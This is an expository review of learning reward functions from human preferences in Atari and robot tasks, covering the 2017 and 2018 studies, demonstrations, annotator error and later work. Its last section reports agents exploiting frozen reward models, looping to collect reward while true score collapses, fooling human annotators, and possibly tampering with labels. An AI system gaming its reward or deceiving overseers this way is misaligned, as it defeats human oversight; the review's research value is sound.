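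The debugging also showed that accuracy on comparisons does not guarantee that a reward model will train an agent well. Rahtz spent a couple of months looking for a bug in how the code normalized pixels and rewards. During that time, the reward model predicted the labels with good accuracy, but the agent could not learn from its output. Later, correcting a mistake in dropout stopped training from working at all, again with no visible change in accuracy.

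Rahtz reran the dot task three times with settings that had worked before, and only one run succeeded. This is a reason for caution about the 2017 results with human labels, each of which comes from a single run. OpenAI made further tests easier by releasing RL-Teacher, its own implementation of the method. *Gathering human feedback* describes it as less than 1,000 lines of code, not counting the agents.

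Larger tests on simulated robots have found a wider gap between learning from preferences and learning from the true score than Christiano and colleagues did. *PEBBLE* reimplemented the 2017 method with PPO, a newer reinforcement learning algorithm, and averaged ten runs on each of three walking and running tasks. Even with up to 2,100 synthetic labels, the 2017 method did not match PPO trained on the true score. *PEBBLE*'s own method matched its counterpart trained on the true score with 1,400 labels. It first lets the agent explore without a goal, so that the early clips show varied behavior, and it reuses old experience by recalculating the rewards whenever the reward model changes. The method taught Hopper a backflip from 50 human labels, while the 2017 team had needed 900.

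Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*. On a walking task with 1,000 synthetic labels, the PPO version of the 2017 method scored 719, compared with 931 for training on the true score. On a simulated acrobatic drone, it reached 55 percent of the performance achieved with a hand-written reward, while their own method reached 88 percent. Both groups used the older method as a baseline for a new one, and their tasks and algorithms differed from the original ones, so these results do not directly contradict the 2017 paper. They suggest that whether the method nearly matches training on the true score depends on the task and the learning algorithm.

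The true score is also not always the right standard. Merk and colleagues found that their hand-written drone reward agreed with human judgment only 60.7 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. In *PEBBLE*, a simulated walker trained on the benchmark's own reward got the maximum score using only one leg, while an agent trained on 200 human labels walked on both legs.

Researchers have also continued to study Atari with human labels. In *OPRIDE* (2026), 15 people with gaming experience each made 50 comparisons per task, and the method outperformed the competing methods on all five games tested. Its agent learns from a fixed set of recorded play and receives no new labels as its behavior changes, so it does not reproduce the 2017 system.

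## The 2018 study: adding human demonstrations in nine Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues, three of whom had co-written the 2017 paper, set out to fix two problems with learning from comparisons alone. First, an agent exploring at random reaches few interesting situations, so its clips look much alike and the annotator can teach it little by choosing between them. Second, comparisons convey only a few hundred bits of information per hour of a person's time. At the estimated rate of 750 labels an hour, choices between two clips can supply at most about 750 bits. By contrast, an hour of recorded play contains 54,000 decisions among 18 joystick actions, although many of those are easy to predict from the ones before.

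Someone who knows a game can show the agent parts of it that random play would almost never reach. But an agent that only imitates cannot do much better than its demonstrator. Ibarz and colleagues therefore used demonstrations to start the agent's training and comparisons to help it improve on what it had copied.

### The training protocol

An expert game tester played each game three to nine times. At 15 decisions per second, the recordings run from about 12 minutes for Breakout to 84 minutes for Qbert. Training then went as follows:

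1. The agent learned to imitate the demonstrations, over 20,000 small batches of recorded steps.
2. The agent played the game, and the system drew 500 random pairs of clips from its play.
3. The annotator labeled the pairs. In some experiments the system added 1,000 automatic labels.
4. The reward model trained on these labels for 50,000 batches.
5. The agent trained on the demonstrations again, for 60,000 batches, this time with rewards from the reward model.
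6. The main loop ran for 500 rounds. In each round the agent played 100,000 steps while the reward model stayed fixed, the annotator labeled new pairs, and the reward model trained for 6,250 batches on all the labels so far.

The agent trains on the demonstrations twice because its learning algorithm needs a reward for every step, including the steps in the expert's demonstrations. In the first pass, the reward model is untrained and outputs small random numbers. That pass mainly serves to produce better clips for the annotator, who starts by judging a clumsy imitation of an expert, whereas the 2017 annotators started with random play.

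### Deep Q-learning from demonstrations

The agent's learning algorithm was DQfD, which Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*. It extends DQN, the DeepMind algorithm that learned Atari games from the score. DQN estimates a value Q(s, a), the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as it can afterwards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value. Training makes the values consistent with one another:

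Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next situation and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there.

This rule goes wrong if the only data are demonstrations. The expert takes one action in each situation, so nothing in the data holds down the values of the others. Some will be too high by chance, the maximum will select them, and the error will spread to earlier situations. Hester and colleagues therefore added a second loss:

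J_E = max [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_E)

Here a_E is the expert's action, the maximum runs over all actions a, and m(a) is zero for the expert's action and a fixed margin for every other action, which Ibarz and colleagues set to 1. If the expert's action has a value of 2.0 and the best alternative has 1.5, the loss is (1.5 + 1) − 2.0 = 0.5. The loss is zero when the value of the expert's action is at least 1 higher than that of any other action, and an agent that picks the highest-valued action then does what the expert did.

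The agent stores its experience in a memory of a million steps and learns by sampling from it. New play eventually overwrites old play, but the demonstrations stay permanently, and the algorithm gives them extra priority when sampling. The margin loss applies only to the demonstrations and continues throughout training, so it keeps pushing the agent toward the expert's choices.

Ibarz and colleagues modified DQfD by leaving rewards out of the replay memory. The current reward model computed them each time the agent sampled a batch, so the agent never learned from outdated rewards.

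### Automatic labels

The 500 initial pairs contain 1,000 clips of the agent's play. For each clip, the system picked a random clip from the demonstrations and recorded the demonstration as better. This added 1,000 labels without any work by the annotator. The method assumes that a random moment of the expert's play is better than a random moment of the agent's early play. That is reasonable in Hero, where the expert averaged 71,000 points, but riskier in a game that the expert played badly.

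Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, extended this idea by treating demonstrations as better than anything the agent does at any point in training. On four tasks outside Atari, their method beat what they call the current standard approach, which first learns a reward from demonstrations and then refines it with preferences. However, their demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward, so the assumption was fairly safe. In a game where the agent comes to outperform its demonstrator, labels that rank the demonstrations higher would become false.

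### What the experiments compared

Six of the nine games came from the 2017 study. Ibarz and colleagues had no demonstrations for Space Invaders, so they dropped it. They added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, three games in which an agent rarely gets far without demonstrations. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the player explores a labyrinth and scores only occasionally.

The 2018 study compared pure imitation, preferences alone, preferences with demonstrations, and preferences with demonstrations and automatic labels. Each setup with preferences ran on four schedules, with 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels, and every run lasted 50 million steps. Most of the labels were synthetic, though some runs used human contractors. Even on the full schedule, the labeled clips covered only 0.68 percent of the agent's experience, since 6,800 pairs of 25-step clips contain 340,000 steps.

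The table shows the scores for the full schedule with demonstrations and automatic labels. The two columns for the true score come from Hester and colleagues, who used the same demonstrations.

| Game | Demonstrator's average | Learned reward, with demonstrations | True score, with demonstrations | True score, no demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 | 5,400 |
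| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 | 275 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 | 2,200 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 | 22,300 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 | 0 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 | 17 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 | 150 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 | 20,700 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 | 1,860 |

Agents trained on the learned reward did better than those trained on the true score in Pong and Private Eye. They reached 62 to 79 percent of the true-score result in Beam Rider, Enduro, Montezuma's Revenge and Qbert, about a third in Hero, about a quarter in Breakout and only 4 percent in Seaquest. The comparison somewhat favors the true score, because Hester and colleagues reported the best stretch of three million steps in each run.

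Ibarz and colleagues objected that comparing their agent with DQfD was unfair, since their agent got feedback on under 1 percent of its steps. They expected DQfD to do very poorly if it saw the true score that rarely, but reported no results for that case. A conference reviewer of their paper thought DQfD on the true score was the proper standard, because labels computed from the score may let the agent reconstruct the score. The reviewer's comparison is more useful for judging how much of the goal the labels conveyed, but Ibarz and colleagues have a fair point about how much feedback each method needs.

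### Where demonstrations helped and where they hurt

With preferences alone, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. In Hero, extra labels did not help unless the agent also had demonstrations. Agents trained on the true score without demonstrations also made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye (last column of the table). A reward function, learned or exact, can reinforce only behavior that the agent tries, and these results suggest that the reward model was not the main obstacle.

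Demonstrations also helped greatly in Qbert. With them and the shortest label schedule, the agent did better than it did with six times as many labels and no demonstrations. Using just a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single playthrough, already improved performance significantly, and using half worked about as well as using the full set.

In Enduro, demonstrations made the agent worse. The expert played relatively poorly, and the trained agents beat the expert in every setup, so the margin loss pulled them toward weaker play. Demonstrations also lowered the scores of Hester and colleagues' agents, which learned from the true score, in Enduro and Pong. Ibarz and colleagues found that adding demonstrations to preferences had no significant effect in Beam Rider, Breakout and Pong, and was possibly harmful in Seaquest.

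Preferences did serious damage only in Private Eye. Imitation is unusually hard to beat there, scoring about 43,000 in Hester and colleagues' tests, slightly more than DQfD trained on the true score. Points are so rare that most pairs of clips end in a tie, so the reward model has little to learn from, and its errors probably led the agent away from a good imitation. Automatic labels reversed the result, presumably because they trained the reward model to favor the expert's play. They also helped in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, but they hurt in Breakout because the expert never used the best strategy, tunneling through the bricks and bouncing the ball behind the wall.

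Ibarz and colleagues report in their published abstract that the method beat imitation in seven games, but in their results section they report that it did so in all except Private Eye. Either way, imitation was easy to beat in most of these games. In Hester and colleagues' tests, it averaged −20.4 in Pong, where the worst possible result is −21, and 3.5 points in Breakout. The imitating network often failed to predict the expert's actions even on the recordings it had trained on.

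### "Superhuman" in two games

Ibarz and colleagues reported strictly superhuman performance on two games, Pong and Enduro, using their demonstrator as the human baseline. The demonstrator lost at Pong by an average of 8 points and never did better than a draw. In Enduro, the demonstrator averaged 641 and had a best score of 803, while the agent scored 1,200.

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) collected record scores as a more demanding standard than the human baseline used in most Atari research, which they regard as a beginner's level. The baseline is 14.6 in Pong and 860.5 in Enduro, while the records are 21, a perfect score, and roughly 9,500. The agent beat the baseline in both games. Its Pong score was close to perfect, but its Enduro score was about an eighth of the record. The Enduro comparison is rough because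 Toromanoff and colleagues extrapolated the record from the distance driven, and an Enduro score depends heavily on how long the game may last.

The result still matters for reward modeling, even if "superhuman" overstates it. An agent that only imitated would have stayed near the demonstrator's level, so the improvement had to come from the preferences. But in the seven other games, the agent beat the demonstrator's average only in Breakout, where scores varied a lot between runs. In Montezuma's Revenge, it reached less than a tenth of that average.

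### Why the Seaquest agent never surfaced

In Seaquest, the agent did not learn to bring its submarine up for air, which capped its score in every setup. Ibarz and colleagues gave two reasons. They had hidden the ends of games from the agent, as the 2017 team had, and the penalty they put in the synthetic labels instead was small. When the submarine ran out of air, the agent took a small loss and the next game followed without a break, with more enemies to shoot. The time it saved by staying down was worth more than the penalty.

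The other reason was that the relative sizes of rewards are hard to learn from comparisons. Collecting all the divers and bringing them to the surface earns far more than shooting an enemy, but the reward model did not learn how much more, so the agent had too little incentive to do it.

### DQN compared with the 2017 algorithm

The 2017 team trained its Atari agents with advantage actor-critic, while the 2018 runs without demonstrations used DQN. Ibarz and colleagues could therefore compare the two on the six shared games, with synthetic labels in both cases:

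| Game | DQN, 6,800 labels | DQN, 3,400 labels | Actor-critic, 5,500 labels | Actor-critic, 3,300 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 3,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 1,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Qbert | 5,800 | 7,800 | 13,000 | 5,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 800 |

Ibarz and colleagues concluded that reward learning works with two very different algorithms, with comparable success. That is fair overall, but the differences on individual games are large. In Enduro, the actor-critic agent learned nothing from synthetic labels, while DQN did well. In Beam Rider, the actor-critic agent scored about three times as much as DQN. A poor score on one game may therefore reflect the learning algorithm more than the labels. The comparison isn't a clean test of the algorithms, because the 2018 system also used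 a single reward model, chose pairs at random and never discarded old labels.

DQN scored lower in Beam Rider and Qbert with twice as many labels. This may be chance, since each setup had only three runs, so modest differences in either table are weak evidence of a real effect.

### How much human time it took

Ibarz and colleagues estimated that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. They calculated human time by assuming 750 labels an hour and adding the length of the recorded demonstrations. The full labeling schedule takes about nine hours and the shortest about an hour and a half, while the demonstrations add at most 84 minutes. To combine results across games, they scaled the scores in each game so that random play was 0 and the best result in any setup was 1. With 3,400 labels plus demonstrations and automatic labels, the lowest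 scaled score in any game was higher than the median score across games with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations.

The estimate leaves out the time it takes to become good enough to demonstrate the task. This omission matters little if an expert is already available, but if nobody can do the task well, the method has no demonstrations to start from.

The same reviewer asked whether people's time would be better spent recording additional demonstrations than providing labels. The study did not test this directly, but half the demonstrations worked about as well as all of them, so more recordings by the same expert would probably have added little in these games.

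Ranking demonstrations may be a less laborious way to use them. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) introduced T-REX, which learns a reward function from 12 ranked demonstrations. Ranking them takes at most 66 comparisons, and T-REX collects no further labels during training. In Qbert, the best demonstration scored 800, but T-REX reached 32,346, more than twice the 2018 result. The agent repeatedly lured an enemy off the edge, a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations. In Hero, however, T-REX scored zero, while the 2018 method reached 35,000.

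### Ideas that did not work

One of several ideas that failed was to phase out the margin loss during training. This bears on another reviewer's concern that permanent demonstrations could hold the agent back when the expert plays badly. Scores in Enduro improved as hoped, but those in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye fell as the loss faded, so the agent still depended on imitation in those two games late in training.

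Because of a small mistake, the black rectangle over the score was in a slightly different position in the demonstrations than in the agent's own view. This reduced scores to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations, apparently because the agent had learned to follow the expert only on screens that matched the recordings almost exactly. The researchers tried adding noise and stronger regularization to make the agent more robust, but every attempt hurt performance significantly.

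Ibarz and colleagues also tried to reduce the number of labels needed by having the policy and the reward model share learned image features. But sharing weights, or copying them from the policy to the reward model, made training unstable.

A version of this idea later worked with a far larger imitation model. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on 9,875 hours of human play in the console game Bleeding Edge, then fine-tuned it on 300 selected recordings. A reward model built on the agent's network predicted synthetic preferences better than one built on random features, whatever the number of labels. About 100 comparisons were enough for over 90 percent accuracy. The task was simple, since the agent only had to reach a chosen launch pad out of three, but its network had learned to interpret the game before the first comparison.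 The 2018 policy had at most 84 minutes of demonstrations to learn from before it produced its first clips.

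## Human annotators compared with labels computed from the score

In their 2018 study, Ibarz and colleagues also had contractors label clips in all nine games, for experiments that used demonstrations and the two longer label schedules. Agents trained on the contractors' labels beat agents trained on synthetic labels in only one game, Beam Rider. They did about as well in most games and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

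The comparison is rough because each setup had only one run with human labels and three with synthetic ones. The human labels also arrived later, because the contractors labeled new clips about every six hours, or roughly every 1.2 million steps of play, while the program labeled them every 100,000 steps.

### Four causes of poor play

An agent trained on synthetic labels can play badly because the reward model fails to fit the labels or because the agent fails to maximize the predicted reward. When the labels come from people, it can also play badly because the annotators make mistakes or want something other than a high score.

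To check the reward model's fit, Ibarz and colleagues compared its loss with the lowest loss any model could reach. The loss on a tied pair is at least log 2, or 0.693, for any model, so this minimum is high in games like Private Eye, where most pairs tie. The reward model's loss stayed fairly close to the minimum in Beam Rider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. It was 50 to 100 percent above the minimum in Hero, Qbert and Seaquest, and more than four times the minimum in Enduro.

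The Enduro agent played well even though its reward model had a high loss. Enduro awards points continuously according to speed, so the program often labeled one of two nearly identical clips as better. The reward model missed these small differences but learned the events that mattered, such as crashes. A high loss doesn't prove that a reward model is bad, so the researchers needed a more direct test.

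### Plotting the learned reward against the score

For that test, they stopped updating a trained agent and its reward model, then recorded the agent's play. They added up the true score and the predicted reward over each stretch of 25 steps, the length of a clip, and plotted one total against the other. They did the same for stretches of 1,000 steps, a little over a minute of play.

If the reward model is perfect, the plotted points lie on a rising straight line. The line's slope and height don't matter, because comparisons don't determine the reward's scale or zero point. Scatter is a bad sign because if stretches with the same score get very different predicted rewards, the agent can increase its reward without scoring more. Timing errors matter less in the longer stretches. If the model predicts a reward half a second early, the prediction and the change in score may fall in different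 25-step stretches, but they will nearly always fall in the same 1,000-step stretch.

With synthetic labels, the points in most games lay reasonably close to a line, especially over 1,000 steps. Ibarz and colleagues concluded that a poor fit between the reward and the score was not the usual cause of low scores. If an agent plays badly when the reward tracks the score this well, it is probably failing to maximize the reward.

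Human labels produced an equally good plot in Enduro. In Qbert, the model trained on them did not distinguish between covering one tile and covering two in a short stretch, but it followed the score well over 1,000 steps. The pattern was similar in Hero. This supports the 2017 team's suspicion that short clips of Qbert confuse people, but suggests that the confusion does not necessarily ruin the learned reward.

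The plots are somewhat biased toward synthetic labels, because they show the best of three synthetic runs next to the only human run. They also cover only situations that the trained agent reached, so they give little evidence of how the model would rate behavior the agent had not tried.

### Why comparisons lose the size of a reward

Some misalignment arises even with a perfectly consistent annotator, because labels don't record how much better one clip is than another. A reward of 10 gets the same label against 11 as against 100. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example in which the missing information changes the best behavior. An agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning some other amount. If the win is 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average and the agent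 should take it. If the win is 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the agent should choose the safe action. An annotator who always picks the clip with the higher reward will rank the win first, the safe action second and the loss last in both cases, so the agent can't learn whether to gamble from any number of these labels.

An inconsistent annotator would convey more information than a consistent one. If people choose the clip with the lower reward more often when the two rewards are close, the frequency of these mistakes indicates how far apart the rewards are, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses this. People seem to behave this way. In the experiments in *S-EPOA* (2024), human labels matched the true reward less often as the difference between two clips shrank.

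Synthetic labels contain no errors, so the reward model has to learn the sizes of rewards from clips that combine several events. A clip with two 10-point events ranks above a clip with one 11-point event but below a clip with one 100-point event. In a game where large rewards are rare, such pairs may hardly ever appear.

### What the contractors taught

In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The reward learned from their labels sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted. In Pong, the agent needed very few synthetic labels, but with human labels its score improved significantly as the number of labels grew.

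The score in Montezuma's Revenge includes no penalty for dying, but the contractors marked down clips in which the agent died, and the agent became passive. The contractors' preference may have come partly from the researchers' instructions. The 2017 instructions described any clip that might show the agent dying as definitely bad, and Ibarz and colleagues say they instructed their contractors in the same way, to judge only the outcome visible in the clip.

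In games that are hard to explore, the contractors preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. These labels created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behavior. Human labels might have been expected to help most in such games, since people can favor promising attempts long before any points arrive.

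A likely reason is that the reward model kept rewarding behavior that the contractors meant to approve only temporarily. Someone who prefers a clip of the agent approaching a door expects the agent to go through it. But the reward model's input is only four screens at a time, so it can reward the approach repeatedly.

Ibarz and colleagues cite *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) as earlier evidence that people are bad at shaping rewards. That study found that the numerical feedback people give depends on how the agent currently behaves. But it also concluded that such feedback allows useful training strategies, and it introduced an algorithm designed to learn from this feedback.

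Ibarz and colleagues attributed the advantage of human labels in Beam Rider to implicit reward shaping, which probably also explains why human labels beat synthetic ones on Enduro and Ant in 2017. They did not explain why shaping would help in Beam Rider when it failed in Pong.

A plot of the gap between the learned reward and the score therefore may not show whether the method worked. The annotator may prefer another way of playing, in which case the method has worked, or may have wanted a high score but rewarded the wrong steps toward it, in which case it has failed.

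Outside games, the annotator is often right to disagree with the reward formula. In the user study in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots with each clip's total reward displayed above it. In some comparisons, most volunteers chose the clip with the lower total because the other clip looked clumsy or indirect. Merk and colleagues trained a drone on 1,000 labels from an annotator who often disagreed with their hand-written reward, and the drone performed the intended loop in simulation and in real flight.

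### How much mistakes matter

Ibarz and colleagues estimated the contractors' error rate at 5 to 10 percent, or 340 to 680 labels on the full schedule. To measure the effect, they added errors to synthetic labels at several rates. Errors at the contractors' rate made little difference in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge, which partly explains the poor result with human labels there. Informative labels are scarce in that game, as in Private Eye, so a few wrong labels can probably outweigh them.

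The study does not explain how the researchers counted mistakes. If they checked the labels against the score, a contractor who deliberately penalized a death would count as mistaken, and the true rate of mistakes would be lower than the reported one.

Random errors also imitate a human annotator only partly. In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues list problems that synthetic labels leave out, including fatigue, misunderstanding the task, repeatedly pressing the same button to finish sooner, and disagreement between annotators. Several of these would bias the labels in a consistent direction, and collecting more labels would not average out that bias.

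Later robot studies report very different levels of disagreement. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), human labels gave an average score of 75.5 across seven datasets, close to the 78.6 from synthetic labels. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), human labels contradicted the true reward 60 percent of the time in one robot-hand dataset and 55 percent in another. That study treats the disagreement as noise, but random answers would contradict the reward only half the time, so people may have been judging by a different standard, at least in the first dataset.

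High agreement doesn't guarantee a useful reward either. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) reports a test where human labels matched the true ranking on 97.6 percent of the pairs the annotator decided. The resulting reward model was the most accurate in the study on held-out comparisons but the worst target for a planner that searched for high-reward actions. On another task, human labels worked better than synthetic ones for the same pairs. Accuracy on a sample of clips evidently reveals little about the few behaviors a strong optimizer will select.

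### Whether people judge rewards or decisions

The standard formula assumes that people compare the total reward in two clips. The program that produces synthetic labels makes this comparison, so experiments with those labels cannot test the assumption. Knox and colleagues argued that people instead judge a clip by how good its decisions are and by the situation it leads to.

They gave the example of two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds toward the wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, it escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. The first clip has more reward because only the scrape incurs a penalty, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

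Their alternative replaces total reward with regret, the amount by which a clip falls short of perfect play:

R = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

Here Q\*(s, a) is the value that DQN tries to estimate (the total reward from action a and perfect play after it), V\*(s) is the highest such value in situation s, and the sum runs over the steps of the clip. Putting −R into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the summed reward gives the probability that a person prefers the first clip.

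Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away, so that V\* is −5 at the start. In the first clip it takes two steps toward the goal, and in the second it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard formula gives each a 50 percent chance of being preferred. But the first clip ends three steps from the goal and has a regret of 0, while the second ends seven steps away and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret formula therefore gives the first clip a 98 percent chance.

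Knox and colleagues tested which formula describes people better by teaching online workers a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, with rewards in dollars, and collecting 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The regret formula predicted these preferences with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. Among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people tended to favor the clip that improved the agent's prospects more.

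Regret predicted individual choices better than the standard formula, but neither predicted them well. A loss of 0.57 roughly means giving a person's actual answer a probability of 57 percent, and a loss of 0.62 means giving it 54 percent. With many labels, both formulas led to near-optimal behavior, and with few labels, regret did so more often. The researchers collected some of the comparisons only to help the standard formula, which did worse than random play without them.

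*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) showed that if people judge by regret, the standard method learns an estimate of the optimal advantage rather than a reward function. The optimal advantage, Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), is the negative of the regret at each step. Its exact value is zero for the best action and negative for all others. Using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the best policy unchanged and speeds up learning, because each step's reward already shows whether the action was right. This may explain why the 2017 method worked despite a doubtful assumption.

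The estimate is less safe than the exact quantity because its errors add up when the agent repeats a loop. As with the undetermined constant in a learned reward, the sign of the total determines whether the agent avoids or seeks the end of the episode. In 1,080 runs on small grids, the researchers compared using the estimate as a reward with taking the action it rated highest. The results differed in 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted the better approach in 73 of them. The reward pits in the Atari games may have been loops with a positive total.

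### Replies and later tests

The regret formula also depends on a doubtful assumption, that people can recognize good decisions. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) give the example of a robot on a grid that should reach a treasure to its right. A person who wrongly believes that the grid wraps around may prefer a clip in which the robot goes left. An agent that knows the left edge is a dead end, and assumes that the person knows this too, will conclude that the edge is valuable in itself.

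They proposed adding the person's estimate of what will follow, accurate or not, to a clip's total reward. The agent learns this estimate separately from the reward, so a false belief distorts the estimate but not the reward. In their simulations, the method recovered the reward even from choices based on mistaken beliefs. This objection matters for reward modeling because one reason to build such agents is to find good decisions that people would miss.

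Recent work has mostly moved away from total reward. *PAWS* (2026) adopts the advantage formula. *SP3O* (2026) takes an intermediate position, assuming only that people understand what the policy they are judging will do next. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids synthetic labels for short clips, on the grounds that labels based on total reward do not match human judgments. It instead compares whole runs, whose total reward includes everything that follows from a decision.

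Another option is to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked groups of nine people different questions about the same pairs of paths. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" instead of which they preferred moved their answers slightly but significantly toward total reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making did not significantly change how well the answers fit regret.

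The Atari contractors' instructions to judge only visible events had a similar purpose and probably only partly succeeded. In another of these experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained ten people to compare total rewards in one game, then tested them in a second. The trained people's answers moved toward the total-reward formula but still fit it less well than untrained people's answers fit the regret formula.

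## Frozen and continually updated reward models: how agents exploited the difference

In most of the 2017 and 2018 experiments, the annotator kept labeling new clips throughout training. Both teams also trained agents without those later labels, and in several games the agents earned high predicted reward while playing badly.

The two teams left out the later labels in different ways. Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training, so their reward model was trained only on unskilled play. Ibarz and colleagues took a reward model that had received labels throughout a successful run, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. A reward model can fail in either case, but failure is more surprising in the second because the model was fully trained.

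### Labels from the start of training only

The 2017 test used synthetic labels, so the annotator made no mistakes, but the agents still did poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to rallies that repeated the same sequence of events indefinitely. Christiano and colleagues explained that the agent meets different situations as it learns, so a reward model trained on its early play captures only part of the true reward. An agent that maximizes this part can behave bizarrely.

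A small example with made-up numbers shows why an agent would choose the rally. Suppose an untrained agent loses every point, so the labeled clips show many lost points and none won. The reward model learns to predict −1 for a lost point and 0 for everything else. The table compares three ways of playing for the same length of time:

| Way of playing | Points won | Points lost | True score | Predicted reward |
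|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner's play | 0 | 12 | −12 | −12 |
| Attacking play | 10 | 4 | 6 | −4 |
| Endless rally | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward model predicts reward exactly for the beginner's play it was trained on, and it correctly scores a rally higher than that play. But for attacking play, it counts the four points lost and not the ten won. The rally therefore earns the most predicted reward, although attacking play has the higher true score.

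To correct this error, the annotator has to compare a clip in which the agent wins a point with a clip of an uneventful rally. The predicted rewards add up to 0 in both, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives each clip a 50 percent chance of being preferred. The annotator prefers the won point, and training raises the predicted reward for winning one. At 0.4 per won point, attacking play earns 10 × 0.4 − 4 = 0, the same as rallying. Above 0.4, attacking becomes the better policy, even if the reward model hasn't learned the exact value of a won point.

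The annotator can give this label only if the agent sometimes wins a point. An agent that has perfected the rally produces only rallies, so every pair of its clips is a tie. Online feedback therefore works best while the agent still occasionally wins a point by luck.

### A frozen reward model from a successful run

For each of their nine games, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the best run on the full label schedule and trained a new agent on it for 50 million steps. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though its reward model was fully trained from the first step. This suggests that training the agent and the reward model together is not a problem in itself.

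In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse. Its predicted reward rose sharply during training while its true score collapsed. It had found loopholes in the reward model that the original agent was not exploiting at the end of its own run.

Ibarz and colleagues thought that badly timed rewards were part of the problem. In some games an agent can exploit the learned reward's errors over short stretches of play. For example, the reward model might give its reward just before the agent picks up an object. This is harmless if the agent always goes on to pick up the object, but another agent may learn to approach and retreat repeatedly, collecting the reward each time.

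In Montezuma's Revenge, the reward model from the best synthetic run had looked well aligned when plotted against the true score, but the plot showed only the original agent's play.

The many tied labels probably contributed to the collapses in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Ibarz and colleagues reported no comparable collapse in the six games other than these two and Hero. Freezing a reward model evidently makes it easier to exploit, but agents do not always learn to exploit it.

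The test used only one reward model per game, so it gives little idea of how often a frozen model would fail. Choosing the model from the best run makes the three collapses more striking, since the other runs probably produced worse models. This choice may also have hidden failures in the remaining games. The published learning curves show only one new agent for each of the three games.

### Whether online feedback prevents reward hacking

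Ibarz and colleagues concluded that keeping a person in the training loop is effective in preventing reward hacking in Atari games. Their evidence supports the slightly weaker claim that online feedback kept reward hacking from lasting. Even with online feedback, the true score sometimes fell temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes. The annotator could then label the exploit as worse, and the reward model would learn to stop rewarding it.

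An annotator has to see an exploit before correcting it. The 2018 system picked clips at random, and its full schedule works out to roughly 50 pairs of clips per 100,000 steps at the start of the main loop and about 5 at the end. Late in training, an exploit that takes up 1 percent of the agent's play therefore has about a 10 percent chance of appearing among the ten clips from a given round, while one that takes up half of the agent's play will almost certainly appear.

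This kind of feedback mostly corrects exploits after the agent has adopted them. That is acceptable in a video game, but not in a task where a single mistake causes serious harm. Feedback on imagined behavior, which researchers tried later, could in principle correct an exploit before the agent acts on it.

The annotator also has to recognize the exploit. Most of the labels in the 2018 study were synthetic, and no exploit could fool the synthetic annotator. People are easier to fool, as OpenAI found with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. The Atari result is therefore good evidence about online feedback from an annotator that is always right, but much weaker evidence about feedback from people. The agents also could not tamper with the labels or the reward model, though an agent with wider access might.

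### Retraining agents to test a reward model

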